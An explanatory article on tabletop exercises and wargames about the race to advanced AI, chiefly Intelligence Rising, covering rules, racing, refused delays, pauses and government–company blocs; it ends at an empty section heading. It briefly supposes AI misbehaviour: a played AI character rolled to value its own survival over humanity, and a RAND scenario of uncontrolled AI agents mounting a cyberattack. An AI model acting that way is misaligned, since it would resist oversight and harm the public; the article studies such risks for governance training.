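# How players behave in tabletop games about the race to advanced AI

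## What these games are and how a session runs

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which people play assigned roles through a developing scenario. A facilitator runs the session, plays the rest of the world and decides what the players' actions achieve. Emergency planners use the format to have a response team talk through who would do what, according to the EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* entry. Armed forces have long trained officers with wargames, which are related but larger.

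Since 2017 researchers have adapted the format to the race to build advanced AI. Players take the roles of AI companies, governments and sometimes the AI systems themselves, and play out the consequences of their choices over an afternoon. Organisers have run some of these games dozens of times, and certain patterns recur. For instance, companies speed up when a rival gets close, and governments tend to side with their own country's firms. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the players and how much from the rules.

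### Decision games, tabletop exercises and wargames

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places the tabletop exercise between the decision game, which takes an hour or two, and the full-scale wargame, which runs for days and occasionally for more than a week. In a decision game, the organiser describes a situation and asks participants what they would do and why. Their answers usually don't change the scenario, and if it does branch, the organiser has generally written the branches beforehand. A full-scale wargame can take a year to plan and often needs several facilitators, note-takers and a "white cell" of people who attend only to rule on what happens.

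A tabletop exercise usually lasts a few hours, and one facilitator can often run it alone. It differs from a decision game mainly in having adjudication, which means deciding the result of an action by judgement, rule or dice. If a player orders a cyberattack, somebody has to decide whether it worked, and everyone then plays on from that result. The drawback is that the facilitator's own beliefs about the world affect the results. A facilitator who thinks hacking is easy will let more of it succeed, and players who notice will probably hack more.

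### Four exercises

Intelligence Rising grew out of a free-form role-play in 2017, which researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University later turned into a structured game. It usually has four teams: the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge offers it as a training workshop for present and future decision-makers. A session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and that "it just doesn't work".

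Radically transformative AI (RTAI) is the most advanced level of AI in Intelligence Rising, and it is both the prize and the danger. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reserve the term for AI with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, greater than those of electricity or the combustion engine. CSER also requires the change to be practically irreversible. Teams reach RTAI by moving up a technology tree, a chart of which AI advances must come before which others.

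The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, built its exercise around *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run more than 30 four-hour sessions, each for 8 to 14 people, and uses them to inform its thinking about how the development of human-level AI might go. Play begins late in the race. In the version on that page, a US company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers, and China has stolen a copy. In the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a 2026 session by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, the roles were the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs.

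Whoever plays the AI needs to know its goals. AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that act on appropriate values, and a misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the AI Futures game, dice can decide the AI's values. Steven Adler, who played the AI, writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that his first job was to roll for them. He got a character that was not evil but would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity.

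RAND, the American policy research organisation, runs "Day After" exercises about sudden AI crises to learn what information, capabilities and plans officials would wish they had. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour version in which 10 to 16 people play senior members of the US National Security Council and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page gives a total in the hundreds.

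RAND calls these tabletop exercises, though they have a lot in common with decision games. Each has only two turns, and RAND writes the scenario in advance. In the exercise Smith and colleagues cover, a huge cyberattack hits the United States in the first turn, and in the second the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The players recommend courses of action to the President, but no rival team responds.

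The Endgame, by D. Scott Phoenix, has the most players of the four games and the loosest rules. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who attended a preview in Berkeley, describes a game with about 40 players, three rounds, and factions that included OpenAI, Anthropic, the US and Chinese governments, "Capital", "The Public" and "The AI". Phoenix was preparing it for a conference audience of AI executives, so it had to be quick to teach. One commenter on the post, who had also played an AI Futures game, said The Endgame took an hour and a half and the AI Futures game more than six hours, well over the four that the AI Futures Project advertises. The commenter thought they had learned roughly as much from The Endgame.

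### A turn from start to finish

Formats differ, but in a game with rival teams, a turn typically starts with the facilitator describing the state of the world, including which company leads, what the newest AI can do, and what has gone wrong since the last turn. Each team then talks in private. For example, if the players running China believe Alphabet is ahead but don't know by how much, they might decide to offer Alphabet a joint safety project and also to break into its network in case it refuses.

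Players then cross the room to negotiate, or open a private channel if the game is online. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that company teams in Intelligence Rising spend much of this time trying to persuade governments that AI safety is important. This is also a natural time for a government and its country's companies to form a bloc and act as one side.

Then each team chooses its actions. Intelligence Rising allows two per turn, and teams choose them without knowing what the others have chosen. At least one must be public, according to the slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, so China can carry out the safety project publicly and the break-in secretly, and Alphabet hears only about the project. Each team also assigns its research capacity. In reality, much of that capacity is compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems. Intelligence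 Rising combines compute, researchers and data into one score, so players experience a blockade of Taiwan's chip exports as slower research.

The facilitator now decides the outcomes of all the actions together, handling the secret ones privately. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator mostly uses six-sided dice, and a five or six is a success. In AI Futures sessions, the facilitator, called "Reality", rolls only when an outcome is uncertain. If China's break-in succeeds, its players learn how far Alphabet has progressed. The facilitator narrates the consequences, and the new state of the world becomes the briefing for the next turn.

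A turn takes about half an hour in both games, but it represents two years in Intelligence Rising and one to three months in AI Futures. A whole game of Intelligence Rising often covers ten to fourteen years. Players' patience is hard to compare between the two games because waiting a turn uses up much more simulated time in Intelligence Rising.

### Pausing and delaying

In these games, "slowing down" can mean either of two decisions. A pause means stopping or slowing development before the most advanced system exists. A delay means holding back a system that is ready to deploy because it may be unsafe. Counts of how often players slow down depend on which decision is meant.

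Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games of Intelligence Rising. No team chose to delay deploying RTAI over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost all the games. In a few games, however, players agreed to slow RTAI down or to develop it jointly. Someone who calls both decisions "slowing down" could report from these games either that players never slow down or that they sometimes do.

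The two decisions also arise at different moments and for different people. Any government or company can propose a pause on any turn, keep to one only partly, or sign one and go on working in secret, so agreed pauses and actual pauses need to be counted separately. Only a team with a finished system can delay deploying it. Several teams often reach RTAI on the last turn of Intelligence Rising, so one game may contain several chances to delay, or none if no team gets that far. A game can have one without the other. For example, governments might hold research back for six years, and then the first company to finish might deploy at once.

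### Who describes the games, and why they run them

Outsiders know about the sessions from three kinds of report. One is a facilitators' review by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which looks back over many games. The three senior facilitators of Intelligence Rising each listed the patterns they had seen, then grouped their answers in a session that a fourth colleague led. They had written records to help them remember, but had filled in the standard form for only 17 of the 43 games. When they write that something happens "often" or "in most games", they are giving an experienced judgement, and it would be a mistake to turn it into a percentage.

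An after-action report is an organisation's write-up of one or more runs of an exercise. Smith and colleagues cover four runs of a single scenario. A dedicated notetaker took notes on the discussions, and RAND analysts then searched the notes for questions that repeatedly divided the players and for capabilities they wished the government had. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, cover repeated runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Such reports are good evidence of what the officials and analysts in the room worried about, but weaker evidence of how people behave when a competitor across the table is about to win.

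A single player's account of one session, such as Adler's, covers the least ground. It can preserve details that a review of 43 games leaves out, such as what a player privately wanted or which goals the AI was assigned by dice roll. But it gives only one viewpoint, and readers can't tell from it whether the session was typical. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page summarizes the endings of more than 30 sessions in a single paragraph, in which governments are "sometimes" inattentive and a world war breaks out "in a few cases".

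Most of these sessions were meant to teach or to help participants think, and measuring behaviour was a secondary aim or not an aim at all. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily pedagogical. Its designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, because they wanted participants to leave thinking it might come sooner than they had expected. To the designers' chagrin, the faster pace turned out to be more accurate than their estimates. CSER does list studying how players think among the game's purposes, after making the risks feel plausible and passing on lessons from AI governance research.

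A game built to measure behaviour would look more like the "alternative conditions" game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention, in which researchers compare the choices people make in different decision-making environments. For the AI race, that might mean playing the same opening twenty times, ten with a way to verify treaties and ten without. In Intelligence Rising, different facilitators could run the game in different ways, even when deciding whether an advanced AI system was safe. RAND repeats its scenarios with fresh groups, which is closer to an experiment, but its staff made small changes between the four runs to sharpen the discussion, which makes the runs harder to compare.

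## Racing and the choice to delay in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalling almost 200 hours. The core rules changed little in that time. In 2023 the designers introduced a "policy tree" of measures for governing advanced AI, but the reviewers excluded every game that used it. The 43 games are therefore close to repeated runs of a single game. Much of what players did is hard to interpret without knowing the rules.

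### The rules of the online version

The designers moved the game online during the COVID-19 pandemic, mainly onto Google Slides and the chat platform Discord. When in-person sessions resumed in 2022, players still used the online materials on their laptops and phones, so the rules were the same in both formats. Facilitators found people more engaged and inventive in person. Online players "tend to lose interest or work on emails or something", Gruetzemacher told Axios. He and his colleagues didn't think this difference changed the stories that emerged, and they reviewed online and in-person sessions together.

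One of the two company teams usually plays an American firm, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and the other a Chinese one, such as Tencent or Baidu. Organisers can add another company if they have more players. Most teams have two or three people.

Each team has scores for four resources: hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. Hard power lets a team take military action. Soft power helps it shape public opinion, attract researchers or pass laws, and cyber power covers hacking and defending against it. Teams can spend their budget on hiring researchers or raising the other three scores. Research capacity is a separate score, which players know as "AI talent".

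The two policy actions a team takes each turn are open-ended. Players describe in their own words what they want to do, and the facilitator works out which resources it draws on and whether it succeeds. With only two actions, a team has to leave some issues unaddressed. For example, a US team that uses one action on its president's re-election and the other on countering disinformation does nothing about advanced AI for two simulated years.

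According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team has to assign all of its research capacity every turn, though a company could put everyone on safety research. A company can keep its research and one of its policy actions secret.

Whether research succeeds depends on dice rolls. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an earlier version of the game in which a project gets one die for each unit of research capacity. If a five or six counts as a success and a project needs only one success, one die completes it a third of the time and four dice about 80% of the time, so a large research team advances much more reliably than a small one.

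Researchers work their way up the technology tree. Avin and colleagues observed that the 2019 tree offered so many routes that some players chose at random, while others settled for the first decent option or fixed on one distant technology. The online version has only two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments.

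Basic research in either lane unlocks products and capabilities for the team to develop. At the first level of the language lane, for instance, a general language model adds a point of research capacity, a text-completion product adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. A team that leads in research therefore tends to grow richer and stronger, which helps it stay ahead.

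The tree has four levels. At the fourth level, teams can develop either of two systems that count as RTAI. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a collection of more specialised AI services that together can do a similar range of work.

New technology also brings "concerns", the game's word for harms such as disinformation or unemployment. Players can use their actions to reduce them. The designers intended companies to race ahead and create concerns unless governments regulate early or plan for what is coming. A shared score called global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls when concerns are left unaddressed or when the US and China commit hostile acts against each other. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it is down to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

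A team wins by getting three points ahead of everyone else in one of the four resources and keeping that lead for a full turn, or by safely developing AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team develops a transformative system without sufficient safety measures.

When a team deploys RTAI, a dice roll called the safety check decides whether the system is safe. Having the safety technologies on the tree improves a team's chances. Even if players agree to slow down until they are highly confident of safety, and everyone keeps the agreement, the ending usually depends on a roll.

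### How companies approach the finish

When all research is public, the companies almost always end up racing each other. They use their policy actions to recruit researchers and poach them from each other. Alphabet might open research hubs in Europe and Africa, while Tencent funds university scholarships and recruits through its popular video games. Companies also favour projects that add to their research capacity, since these speed up all their later work.

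In the first couple of turns, players mostly talk about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially in games played before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. They usually bring up catastrophic risks later, when the companies have already competed for several simulated years.

When companies lobby for safety, they approach both governments, including the rival country's. Sometimes they back this lobbying by assigning researchers to safety projects, occasionally in coordination with each other, or by setting up a joint safety organisation with a government. But a company trying to reach RTAI puts most of its capacity into basic research unrelated to safety, because that research unlocks the next level. When RTAI is close, the company rushes to research the safety technologies it still lacks, encourages others to do the same, and prepares to deploy.

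Leaving safety this late is risky. Suppose a company has six dice and lacks two safety technologies, each of which needs one success. If it rolls three dice for each, it gets both about half the time. If it starts a turn earlier and splits its dice the same way on both turns, it gets both about 83% of the time.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also give reasons why a company can't count on borrowing another company's safety research at the last minute. The other company may have kept the research secret to avoid revealing how its AI works. Even if the research is public, the borrower may lack the skills to use it or the time to adapt it to a different system.

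The facilitators call it hypocritical for companies to preach safety and then cut corners. Some of this behavior clearly is hypocritical, such as when a company promises in writing to finish all the safety research first and then secretly presses ahead. But a company that sincerely wanted safety would behave in much the same way if it were unwilling to fund safety work alone and fall behind a rival that spent nothing. It would ask governments to fund the work or require it of everyone, and keep racing in the meantime. Audits could have helped by showing each company what the others were doing, but players rarely made them a priority.

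Players raced in earlier versions of the game too. Avin and colleagues found that in almost all their structured games, players kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved risky or destabilising. CSER lists victory conditions among the later additions to the game, so the chance of an official win can't fully explain the racing. But the evidence is thin. The designers had run only a few structured games by then, and players can infer a goal from a technology tree even if nobody has told them how to win.

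### The choice to delay

When facilitators offered teams the choice to delay deploying RTAI, no team delayed over imminent safety concerns. This was despite players usually having heard a lot about safety by that point, and perhaps having given speeches about it.

Ignorance of the risks is a poor explanation for the racing. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the participants worked in AI development or governance or were training to. In another 14, at least a couple of participants did. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members are generally well aware of AI risk and many of whom work on it.

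Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report the odds that teams faced, so readers can't tell how many of these decisions to deploy were reckless. A team that has all the safety technologies and expects to pass the check nine times out of ten has a reasonable case for deploying, while a team that expects to fail half the time has a much weaker one. Their wording also doesn't rule out other kinds of delay, such as holding back a system to use it as a bargaining chip.

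Waiting was also risky. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events in the games, so a team that held back a finished system for two years could lose it to a rival. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. And since RTAI often arrived on the last turn, a team that delayed might have had no turns left to make its system safer.

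### Early pauses and safety champions

Some players slowed down earlier in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that pausing before AGI or CAIS frequently led to better outcomes because it allowed time to verify safety before AI became too advanced. They say this caution often prevented catastrophe, but they also call it "perhaps less realistic".

It is unclear how much the pause itself improved outcomes. Avin and colleagues found that players agreed on safety more easily when they were inclined to cooperate, had started cooperating early, or recognised a common threat. Such groups are probably also more willing to share research and less likely to fight, and according to the later review, military conflict never improved a game's outcome. The games with a pause might therefore have gone better than most even without it. Researchers could test this by imposing a pause on randomly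 chosen groups and comparing them with the rest.

A pause could still plausibly help directly. Each extra turn gives teams another chance to research the safety technologies they lack, and postpones the roll that decides the fate of the world. The benefit depends on players using the time for safety, but they may lose interest. Facilitators sometimes saw governments act strongly on AI safety early on and then turn to other goals.

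In almost every game, at least one team became a champion of AI safety, sometimes only midway through, perhaps as players began to recognise the risks. Players in the role of the Chinese government often put research capacity into safety and raised the subject with US companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that a champion often helped steer the game towards safer deployment, but a good ending was far from certain even with a strong champion.

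They suggest that some players may have brought their own views into the role, while others may have been cynically seeking soft power. The second motive makes sense under the rules, since a big enough lead in soft power wins the game.

A player who champions safety, whatever the motive, may have no say over the first advanced AI system. If the Chinese government campaigns for safety but Alphabet builds the system first, Alphabet's players decide what to do with it. Even in public-private partnerships, which are joint projects short of full state ownership, US companies often kept the final decision on deployment.

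One team can champion safety and all the teams can agree to a pause, yet the team that builds AGI may still deploy it without delay. In an invented example, China's players propose joint safety research on the second turn and keep pressing for it. By the third turn, all four teams agree to stop advancing for two years and research safety instead. On the fifth turn, Alphabet has AGI ready. China asks it to wait, and the facilitator explicitly offers the option to delay. But Alphabet's players have most of the safety technologies and suspect that Tencent is only one good roll behind, so they deploy. The game may well end well, partly because the pause improved Alphabet's odds.

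### What the facilitators counted

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly use words rather than numbers to describe how often things happened. The table gives their wording for the main claims about racing and slowing down, and for a few related claims.

| What happened | How often, in the words of Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Is there a count? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race when all research is public | "almost always" | No |
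| At least one team champions AI safety | "almost every game" | No |
| The facilitator explicitly offers a delay | "almost all games" | No |
| More than one team reaches RTAI on the final turn | "often" | No |
| A pause before AGI or CAIS improves the outcome | "frequently" | No |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | "quite a few games" | No |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for compute | "around a third of the most recent games" | A rough fraction of an unstated number |
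| Players agree to slow RTAI down or develop it jointly | "few games" | No |
| Someone breaks such an agreement | "usually" | No |
| A team delays RTAI over imminent safety concerns | "no team" | Zero, out of an unstated number of offers |

Most of the firm numbers are about the sessions themselves, such as how many there were and who attended. A form that the facilitators filled in after some of the games asked them to rank how strongly eleven themes had featured, including agreements, espionage and military threats, but they don't publish the results. They also don't define their frequency words, so "often" may not mean more games than "quite a few".

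The claim that no team delayed is more reliable than the others, though it too relies partly on memory. Two facilitators with the same experience could easily disagree about whether something happened often. But a team that had RTAI ready and decided to wait would have been the only one in four years, and its facilitator would probably have remembered it.

A count of zero can also give a rough upper limit on how willing teams were to delay. Suppose facilitators made 40 offers, each team had the same probability *p* of accepting, and no team's answer affected another's. The chance that all 40 offers were refused is then (1 − *p*)^40. If *p* were 10%, this would happen only about 1.5% of the time, so *p* was probably lower. But it would happen about 45% of the time if *p* were 2%, so teams could easily have been slightly willing to delay without any of them accepting.

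The upper limit is commonly set at the *p* that would give the observed result a 5% chance. For 40 refusals, that *p* is about 7%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* tries without a success. Here it gives 3/40, or 7.5%.

The figure of 40 offers is a guess. "Almost all" of 43 games could mean 42 or 36, and some games ended before anyone reached RTAI, for instance because one side gained a decisive lead in cyber power. But a game in which three teams deployed could have included three offers. The upper limit would be about 14% with 20 offers and about 5% with 60.

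The offers also weren't independent. The same three facilitators ran all the games and exchanged lessons as they went, many of the players came from similar circles, and two teams in the same game would have been reacting to the same events. If this meant that teams tended to answer alike, 40 offers would be weaker evidence than 40 unrelated ones, and the true upper limit would be higher than 7%.

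### When several teams deploy at once

Several teams can reach RTAI on the same final turn if one publishes a research breakthrough that the others build on, or if the facilitator announces one by someone outside the game. A last-minute theft can also let a rival catch up. Teams choose their actions without seeing anyone else's, so a company may commit to deploying without knowing that another is about to do the same.

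Each team then makes its own safety check, and if any of the systems is unsafe, the story ends badly. Suppose that each system has an 80% chance of being safe and that the rolls are independent. Two systems are both safe 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and three are all safe only 51% of the time, even though each team sees itself as taking a one-in-five risk. Each of the three systems would need about a 93% chance of being safe to bring the combined chance back up to 80%.

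Separate rolls may exaggerate the danger. If two companies used the same safety method, or if one had stolen its system from the other, their systems would probably share many flaws and tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where all three systems are safe or none is, the combined chance stays at 80%.

The same example shows why a team gains little by delaying alone. Suppose another turn of safety research would raise a system's chance of being safe from 80% to 95%. If one of the three teams waits and the other two deploy immediately, the chance that all three systems are safe rises from 51% to 61%. If all three wait, it rises to 86%. A team that waits alone gives up its place in the race and still faces a 36% chance that at least one of its rivals' systems is unsafe. To wait together, the teams would need to agree while they still had time to delay.

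## How companies and governments work together in Intelligence Rising

Company teams usually race with help from their governments, and sometimes a government takes over a company. When a system is ready, a company, a government or a partnership of the two may decide whether to deploy it, depending on deals players made several turns earlier.

### Three kinds of race

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe three kinds of race. In the first, companies compete with each other while their governments leave them alone and ignore the risks. In the second, which appeared in most games, governments compete through the companies they back, by funding them, buying their services or setting up public-private partnerships. In the third, which appeared in "a large minority" of games, governments compete directly. Governments in these games had often nationalised a company first, because the companies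 had stronger research teams.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues count partnerships as nationalisation in that "large minority", but they also list partnerships among the ways governments back companies. A joint project between the US government and Microsoft could therefore belong to either kind of race, and readers can't tell how often a government took full ownership of a company.

When both governments mostly leave companies alone, US companies have the best chance of reaching RTAI first because they have more talent. The race can be closer if only the Chinese government gets involved. But companies left alone often neglect safety, and China sometimes responds with force, especially when the two leading companies are both American and are cutting back on safety to beat each other. The US government may then have to defend the companies it had left alone to help them win.

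Active governments don't always give safety more attention, though. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris, not one of the 43 games, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and Gruetzemacher, who was facilitating, warned that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Later, when human-level AI was within reach, no team put any resources into safety research for a whole turn.

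### How blocs form

The Chinese government and its company, Tencent or Baidu, often behave as one team. Facilitators introduce them as separate teams and nobody tells them to cooperate, but their players spend most of their turns planning together at the same table. They can therefore plan their four policy actions as a set. If China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to RTAI, for instance, they might launch a joint cyber operation to stop the project or steal it.

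The US government has to work harder for this kind of support. Its players spend the early turns trying to persuade US companies to join forces with them or at least agree on a strategy. The companies typically side with the US or another Western government, but they often want something in return, such as favourable regulation. They have bargaining power because they grow so large that their research capacity and spare cash can match or exceed what the government can commit to AI.

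These bargains are often about autonomous weapons. The US government wants them but has less research capacity than the companies, so it asks a company to develop them. The company's players argue about it among themselves and sometimes refuse. In quite a few games they agreed in exchange for government resources, and many times they did the research in secret.

US companies also act without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies do. The secrecy rules are the same for both, but Tencent's players would struggle to hide a project from the Chinese government's players, who sit beside them and help plan the turn. Alphabet's players sit at their own table, so they can promise the US government one thing and do another.

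Much of this difference seems to come from beliefs players held before the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute it to Chinese companies' inclination to support the state when it asks. In the game, however, "Tencent" is played by two or three people, usually European or American, who act on what they believe about Chinese companies. The briefing may have influenced them too. For the 2019 version, Avin and colleagues wrote sheets introducing players to their organisations and characters.

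That version was designed partly to explore how companies and states would get along. Its designers wanted to see, for example, how far governments would "pick up the tab" for harms caused by their own companies. They found that several kinds of alliance could last, including between two governments and even between the heads of different AI labs. Each player had a specific job, such as Alphabet's CEO or the head of its AI lab, which may have given people with the same job a reason to talk. The blocs in the later review mostly follow national lines.

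A bloc can also pool its cyber power to defend a lab, though the defense can still fail on a dice roll. Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often leads in research while the other leads in cyber power, which gives the second bloc both a reason and the means to steal the first bloc's secrets.

### From joint projects to state control

Around the middle of the game, companies and governments tend to set up joint organisations. US companies might form an industry body for AI safety, or a company and a government might partner to develop new capabilities. Towards the end, governments often try to take more control. China might nationalise Tencent, while the US might take a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division or bring the company into a partnership to build and deploy advanced AI. Players propose these deals in their own words, so the facilitator must work out what each one changes.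 Two teams may merge, or the facilitator may add a new organisation to the game.

Nationalising a company can give a government an immediate advantage. In one example from the review, China nationalises Baidu and gains enough cyber power for a decisive lead. Such a lead can win the game, so China might not need to build RTAI.

A US partnership often leaves the company with the final decision on deploying RTAI, while the government keeps the military power to protect it. This is an odd bargain for the government, which may have to fight a war over a system whose deployment it can't prevent. It also leaves the decision with companies, which the facilitators considered generally more careless about safety than either government, especially near the end of the game. Moving the decision to the government might not have changed much, however, since no team delayed over imminent safety concerns.

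Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the Defense Production Act as a law that effectively lets US federal agencies take over a company's operations when they are critical to national security. Players very rarely used it. The facilitators explain that by the later stages, companies had gained enough soft power and wealth to avoid such drastic action.

The facilitators also make US nationalisation harder by requiring extra checks, because they regard full nationalisation as acceptable in China but not in the West. The US government may have to roll for opposition in Congress, or beat the company in a contest of soft power that represents a legal battle.

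Extra rolls can greatly lower a government's odds. A government that needs one success from four dice gets it about 80% of the time. If it also needs one success from two dice to get past Congress, its chance of passing both checks falls to about 45%. A legal battle could be harder still. If the government and the company each roll four dice and a tie goes to the company, the government wins only about 35% of the time. The government's chances get worse as the company gains soft power, yet US governments that try to nationalise a company typically wait until late in the game.

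Full nationalisation in the US is therefore rare in the games partly because of the facilitators' rulings, and facilitators didn't all handle it the same way. Congress and the courts would probably resist in reality too, but we can't learn from the games how strongly. We can learn more from how players respond to the obstacles, which is often to settle for a partnership.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that nationalisation, especially alongside international agreements, gives teams the best chance of winning. They largely credit it for China's greater success in organising its own side to develop safe RTAI. Nationalisation could plausibly help, since a single team can move all its researchers to safety at once and has no domestic partner secretly working against it. But the players running China also tended to prioritise safety, so it is hard to separate the effect of state ownership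 from that of the players' caution. A reckless government could nationalise a company and make things worse. The facilitators recommend that governments assess the option early, with ample safeguards, so that they don't have to improvise.

Players often resisted the opposite idea, that a single company could grow rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators weren't sure whether this resistance reflected a realistic view of markets or a failure of imagination. They pointed out that the East India Company achieved similar dominance in the 1700s.

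### Why governments react late

Governments in the games usually make policy in response to something that has already gone wrong. Even when companies are pursuing RTAI or automating jobs on a large scale, some government players are still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons. They use most of their other actions to pursue national advantage.

The order of play explains part of the delay. Suppose Alphabet develops automated propaganda on the second turn. The US government chose its actions for that turn without seeing Alphabet's, so it can't respond until the third turn, two simulated years later. By then, Alphabet is working on something else. If Alphabet did the research in secret, the government may not have expected the technology.

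Governments also have too few actions. Suppose companies create three concerns each turn, and each concern takes one action to resolve. The two governments have four actions between them, which is enough to keep up. But if each spends one on national advantage, only two are left, and the backlog grows by one concern every turn.

The US government loses more of its actions to elections. Before an election, players sometimes use their actions purely to improve their party's chances. Elections come every two turns and can also upset treaties. A dice roll decides the result, adjusted for factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. AI comes up as an election issue from the first or second turn, but it decided presidential elections in only a few games, and only at the end.

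Government players often struggled to come up with inventive regulation, and the facilitators take this as a reason for governments to consult outside experts early. Most players also seemed unaware that their early choices would limit their later ones. In fairness, they had about half an hour per turn to do a job that wasn't their own, while a real government has large staffs to draft its policies. But they had a big advantage over a real government because they knew from the victory conditions what might be coming.

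Gruetzemacher and colleagues see the same lag in history. They say it took roughly a century of regulating cars before death rates from crashes began to bottom out, and that social media went unregulated for more than a decade. They designed the game with this pattern in mind, so the game is weak evidence that governments will be slow to deal with AI. They also observed that even governments that planned ahead often did too little to keep pace with the companies. This observation is more useful because the design was meant to reward planning.

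### The stability track

Neglected concerns lower the global stability score. In the facilitators' example, it dropped from 7 to 2 or 3 by turn four. If that drop took three turns, stability was falling by about 1.3 to 1.7 points per turn. At that pace it would reach zero on the fifth or sixth turn, and everyone would lose at about the time companies were trying to deploy RTAI.

The example isn't an average. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that slow policy "nearly always" lowered stability, but they don't report how often it ran out.

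The 2019 version had a similar score called "world chaos", which Avin and colleagues used to represent the harmful side effects of AI, including the possibility that hype about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change. In both versions, the designers decided that AI's harms would make the world less stable, so a falling score isn't evidence that they would, though it does reflect how many problems players left unaddressed. Neglecting these problems can also slow the US government further, because unrest over unemployment affects the next election roll and gives players another reason to spend their actions on staying in power.

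### How players portray China and the United States

Facilitators found that players usually portrayed China as more responsible and predictable than the US, and at least as serious about AI safety. When China won the race, it had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who live in the UK and the US and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, write that they gradually became more accepting of a Chinese win. They would be most comfortable with one if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states.

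Probably few of the people who portrayed China knew it first-hand. Of the 43 games, 27 were for groups in Europe, 7 for groups in the US and 1 for a group in Singapore, while 8 were fully remote. None was for a group in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the players as predominantly American and European, though some may have been Chinese. Many were much more comfortable in Western roles, but the facilitators doubt that this comfort made their portrayals more accurate.

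Outsiders may see China as steadier than it is because they know less about its internal disputes. An American player can easily imagine a president fighting with Congress, while a Chinese leader's rivals are harder to picture. Military wargames seem to have a similar problem. RealClearWorld's *A Wargame To Take Taiwan, From China’s Perspective* (2025) describes an exercise at Syracuse University in which 25 international experts planned an invasion from Beijing's side. China's military has not fought a major conflict since 1979 and suffers from political interference in its command, but most wargames portray it as competent and fully efficient, according to a War on the Rocks account of a game played from China's perspective. Political decisions are probably even harder to portray. According to Lawfare, designers have found it much more difficult to make convincing games about wartime politics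 than about military operations, because the two need such different information.

The rules also help China look steady. The US team faces an election every two turns and extra checks if it tries to nationalise a company, while the facilitators describe no comparable obstacles for China. China's position in the race may also matter, because a team that is behind in research has good reason to encourage the leaders to slow down and work on safety, even if it plans to race once it catches up.

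Some evidence supports role-play by outsiders. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices predicted decisions in conflicts poorly when asked to imagine themselves in someone else's position. When people took on the roles and interacted with each other, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. So players don't necessarily need to be experts on China to learn something about how China might respond to a rival. But this probably depends on giving them a realistic idea of what China wants, and nobody can yet check players' decisions about RTAI against real ones.

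Governments that were careful about building AI safely could still be willing to start a war over who built it first. China's players sometimes invaded Taiwan for its chip factories, and Chinese blocs sometimes attacked a US company that was about to win.

Portrayals of the US varied more, particularly after an election. Gruetzemacher told Axios that who holds power in the US tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game. He and his colleagues found that players portrayed a newly elected or re-elected Republican president in widely different ways, and they interpret this as a sign of how uncertain such a president's real behaviour would be. But they also found that even US citizens had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, so some of the variation may come from the difficulty of changing roles mid-game.

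The facilitators would like to compare their results with games in other parts of the world. They could run the same rules with groups from China to find out how much the players' backgrounds matter. They could also have the Chinese team roll for a leadership struggle every two turns, as the US team does for an election, and see how steady it remains.

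## Agreements to slow down in Intelligence Rising and why they break

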